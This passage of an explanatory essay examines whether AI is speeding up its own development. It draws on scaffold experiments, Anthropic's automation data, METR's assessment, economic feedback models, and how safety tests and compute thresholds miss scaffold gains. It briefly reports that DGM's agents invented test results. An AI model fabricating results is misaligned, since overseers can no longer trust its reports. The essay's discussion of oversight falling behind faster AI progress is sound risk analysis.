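2. Better research agents help AI companies make new models faster.
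3. The new models write better scaffolds and do better research, so the next cycle takes less time.
4. Models eventually improve faster than people can test and oversee them.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites the chief executives of Meta and Anthropic as taking seriously versions of the idea that AI could speed up its own development. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop at CSET, Georgetown University's technology policy centre, describes other experts as divided. Some see signs of fully automated AI research, with people losing the ability to understand and control the results, while others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

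### Which steps the experiments test

Scaffold experiments most directly test whether better scaffolds make better research agents. AIDE²'s evolved agents, for example, beat their starting agent on external machine-learning contests. Most of the other evidence comes from bug-fixing benchmarks, where a patch can pass the tests without being useful. According to a summary in METR's research notes, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

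Some evidence also suggests that better models write better scaffolds. GPT-4 improved STOP's improver, while GPT-3.5 made it worse. But strong models seem to depend less on their scaffolds. Claude Opus 5, for example, did about equally well without Claude Code's editing tools. New models may therefore write better scaffolds but gain less from them.

The experiments hardly test whether better research agents lead to new models sooner, because nearly all of them keep the weights frozen. AlphaEvolve did speed up part of Gemini's training, but making a leading model also depends on training compute, experiment time and research judgement, which a scaffold search leaves out. A better scaffold doesn't supply more chips. A loop can score a scaffold edit in hours, but a change to a model's main training phase may need a long and expensive run to show whether it works at full scale. People also choose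 the tasks and the score before a scaffold search begins, whereas a researcher has to decide which questions are worth the compute.

The economist Tom Cunningham makes a similar distinction in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026). Agents do well where they can try many ideas cheaply, and he gives prompts and scaffolds as an example. He expects the main training phase to be harder for them because feedback is slow and expensive. If he is right, agents could be very good at improving scaffolds but contribute little to new models.

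None of the experiments measures whether oversight keeps up with faster AI development, but they show the problem on a small scale. DGM's agents invented test results, and a long run can change code faster than people can read it. Automating research could also increase the need for oversight if the agents introduce more errors than people do.

### What Anthropic has measured

Much of the public data on the step from research agents to new models comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80% of the code accepted into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers still direct and review the work.

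In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the increase still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

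A standard economic formula shows how a large rise in code can go with a much smaller rise in research. Suppose research output depends on code $K$ and all other work $W$ like this:

$$Y = K^{1/3}\,W^{2/3}$$

If the exponent on code is 1/3, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work doubles the output. If the exponent were 1/2, output would be 2.8 times as high. If half the new code were padding, the real increase in code would be fourfold, and with an exponent of 1/3 output would be only 1.6 times as high.

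In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

The 26% is a share of the work, so it doesn't directly measure speed. If that share took no human time and the rest took as long as before, the same staff would finish in 74% of the time, or 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the rest, or smaller, because supervision takes time and Claude may be leading the less important projects. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and automation is plausibly almost complete by the end of that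 year. For that to happen, a trend measured over about six months would have to continue for more than twice that long.

Staff estimates of how much faster they work are not reliable either. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. In a follow-up, METR (2026) judged that AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier. But the data were weak, partly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

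### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports earlier in 2026. In the second review, published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its case on automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR criticized for its sample size and how it framed the questions.

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for the new assessment. They published their report on 5 November, and thezvi quotes much of it. METR estimates that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

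The main public evidence is a benchmark index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025:

| Source of the estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | AECI |
| METR's report | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | AECI, including newer unreleased models |
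| Anthropic staff, in informal polls | About 12 times | Their own productivity with the best internal model |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference between the first two rows to the newer models. The higher figure is harder to check because outsiders can't test those models. METR itself considered the polls very weak evidence, since respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

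METR also had data on training efficiency, computing power, staff numbers and spending on agents, and interviewed about 15 key staff. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI use, though Infobae reports that this number is very uncertain. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

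A change in the kind of model could also explain the speedup. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that separate trends for reasoning models and older models fitted those three best. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved roughly two to three times as fast as older models. METR's baseline period includes both kinds. If progress ran at one unit a month in the first half of that period and two units a month ever since, the baseline would average 1.5 units a month. Progress after October 2025 would then look 1.33 times as fast as the baseline, even though nothing had changed in that month.

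METR acknowledges that early growth may have been unusually low. It also warns that AECI could overestimate the acceleration because it focuses on tasks with checkable answers, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of the report. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. METR's team still disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

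### Who paid and what the public can check

According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies, including Anthropic, give it access to models and free use of them. This is better than a paid review, but METR still depends on the companies for access. Anthropic invited this assessment while preparing to sell shares on the stock market.

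The redactions are a bigger problem. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and say which findings depended on removed material, but readers can't check how METR arrived at the 80% share or why it saw no serious bottlenecks. The public benchmark trend supports an acceleration, but the claim that AI caused most of it depends much more on METR's judgement.

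Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

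### Whether METR and Anthropic disagree

In September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. According to thezvi, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's "around twice" sounds like a contradiction, but it covers acceleration from every cause. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI is

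$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) = 1.72$$

That is less than a twofold speed-up. METR also included models that finished training as late as September or October, and a few months of faster progress need not count as sustained. The central estimates are therefore compatible. But at the top of METR's range, a threefold overall speed-up would mean a 2.6-fold speed-up from AI, which would conflict with Anthropic's finding.

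They may still disagree about what the evidence means. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. McCandlish writes that he shares many of METR's conclusions and that Anthropic's upcoming report will cover where the company stands under that policy.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

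Much of the dispute is about how much a company's overall progress speeds up when its staff work faster, since researchers who work twice as fast still share the same computers. When Anthropic's staff reported that the Mythos model had made them about four times as productive, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author expects that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, and interprets a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying that they would need to work about eight times as fast.

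A simple formula shows how much depends on this. Suppose staff work $L$ times as fast and overall progress becomes $L^\beta$ times as fast. Each view then implies a value of $\beta$:

| Staff speed-up needed to double progress | $\beta$ | Progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Progress if staff are 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 0.43 | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
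| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 0.33 | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 0.19 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

The same poll answer of 12 can therefore imply anything from a moderate speed-up to almost a tripling. If the staff exaggerated, as the developers in METR's trial did, all these figures would be too high. Better polling would not settle $\beta$, which depends on how well extra thinking can make up for limited compute.

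### When the loop would sustain itself

AI progress can speed up without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham and eight other economists also wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which models how AI may speed up AI research. In a summary for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill say they avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to explosive or fully autonomous growth. They ask how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

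*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* gives a condition for AI to speed up AI development without human input. Each generation of agents must improve the next by more than the previous generation did, so the ratio $r$ of each gain to the one before it must be above 1.

Whitfill and Cunningham break the overall feedback into separate effects. A simplified version, with invented numbers, multiplies three of them:

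$$r = a \times b \times c$$

Here $a$ is the percentage by which research work grows when agents get 1% better, $b$ is the percentage by which the discovery of better training methods speeds up when research work grows by 1%, and $c$ is the percentage by which the next agents improve when discovery speeds up by 1%. If $a$ is 1.5, $b$ is 0.4 and $c$ is 1, then $r$ is 0.6. An initial gain of 10 points leads to further gains of 6, 3.6 and so on, which shrink toward zero and bring the total to 25 points. If $b$ were 0.8, $r$ would be 1.2 and each gain would be larger than the last.

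Scaffold experiments mostly provide evidence about $a$, because they show how much more work an agent can do. Whitfill and Cunningham think the most uncertain relationship is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, which roughly combines $a$ and $b$.

Today's loop does not meet the condition, because people are still part of it. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and McCandlish describes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. A doubling in speed could also occur with an $r$ below 1, since weak feedback can raise the pace once before it levels off. A speed-up that kept increasing while human effort and the growth rate of compute stayed constant would be evidence of self-sustaining growth.

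### Bottlenecks, shrinking gains and human goals

Sceptics expect the loop to run into limits. Whitfill and Cunningham list several, including shortages of data and of compute for training models, running them or doing experiments. If a company has enough compute for only ten large experiments a month, a thousand extra research agents can help choose and prepare those experiments but can't increase their number.

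Agents may partly get around this by using compute better. AIDE²'s final agent shortened its prompts, which gave it more attempts for the same money. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Whitfill and Cunningham don't find the evidence for any of the limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

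The scaffold experiments support the argument from diminishing returns. Almost any one of ELITE's first edits produced most of its final gain, and established scaffolds differ little on familiar coding tasks. METR's staff had also thought a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, because easy discoveries run out, but most of those who worked on the assessment now believe it happened. That counts against an immediate slowdown, but one year of faster progress can't show how long the acceleration will last.

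AI can speed up AI development even while people choose which models to train, which results matter and when to stop. METR found a doubling with people still in charge. Their control is a good reason to deny that AI development is autonomous, and it would also allow a company to slow down if the people in charge recognized a problem in time.

Even rapid progress in models might change the wider world slowly. technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes faster improvement of models and scaffolds from the social and economic effects, which depend on adoption and other barriers. This is a strong objection to forecasts of sudden economic growth, but a weaker answer to METR's concern that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly, because a model can have such an ability before many people use it.

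### Why a release test can go out of date

Two practical problems arise even if the loop never runs away. The first concerns safety tests before a model's release. A test measures the model in a particular scaffold, and someone may find a better one later. In the notation used earlier, the tester measures $J(\theta, \Sigma_{\text{test}})$, but the best score anyone could get from the same weights is $J^*(\theta)$. The difference

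$$J^*(\theta) - J(\theta, \Sigma_{\text{test}})$$

is the ability the test missed. Nobody can calculate it, because nobody knows the best possible scaffold.

The choice of scaffold can greatly change how many tasks a model solves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about three times as many SWE-bench tasks in DGM's best scaffold as in its starting one, though a competent tester would not have used such a simple starting scaffold. On unfamiliar kinds of task, even a good scaffold may leave much of a model's ability unused. Claude Opus 4.8 did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could change its own tools.

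Testers can reduce the risk by trying several strong scaffolds and running a short scaffold search on the ability that worries them, such as breaking into computer systems. They also need to leave a margin below any danger threshold and repeat the tests when much better scaffolds appear. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can restrict access after a bad result, but it can't take back weights it has already published.

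### Why compute thresholds miss scaffold gains

The second problem affects laws that use training compute to decide which models need extra safety measures. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A scaffold search runs a model many times but doesn't train it, so the model's total stays the same however much the agent improves. The Mendel Gödel Machine's large gain on Polyglot added nothing to its model's training compute.

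Scaffolds are only one reason compute is an imperfect measure. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl point out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that large gains in mathematics and science during 2025 came mostly from reasoning methods rather than larger training runs. Similarly, METR found that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration.

A compute threshold is still useful because regulators can apply it before a model is finished, and the choice of model usually matters more than the scaffold. It works worst for models just below the limit, because a new scaffold can make them as capable as some models above it. Lawmakers could add a second trigger based on measured abilities, but it would catch these models only if the tests used scaffolds about as good as the ones people will build later.
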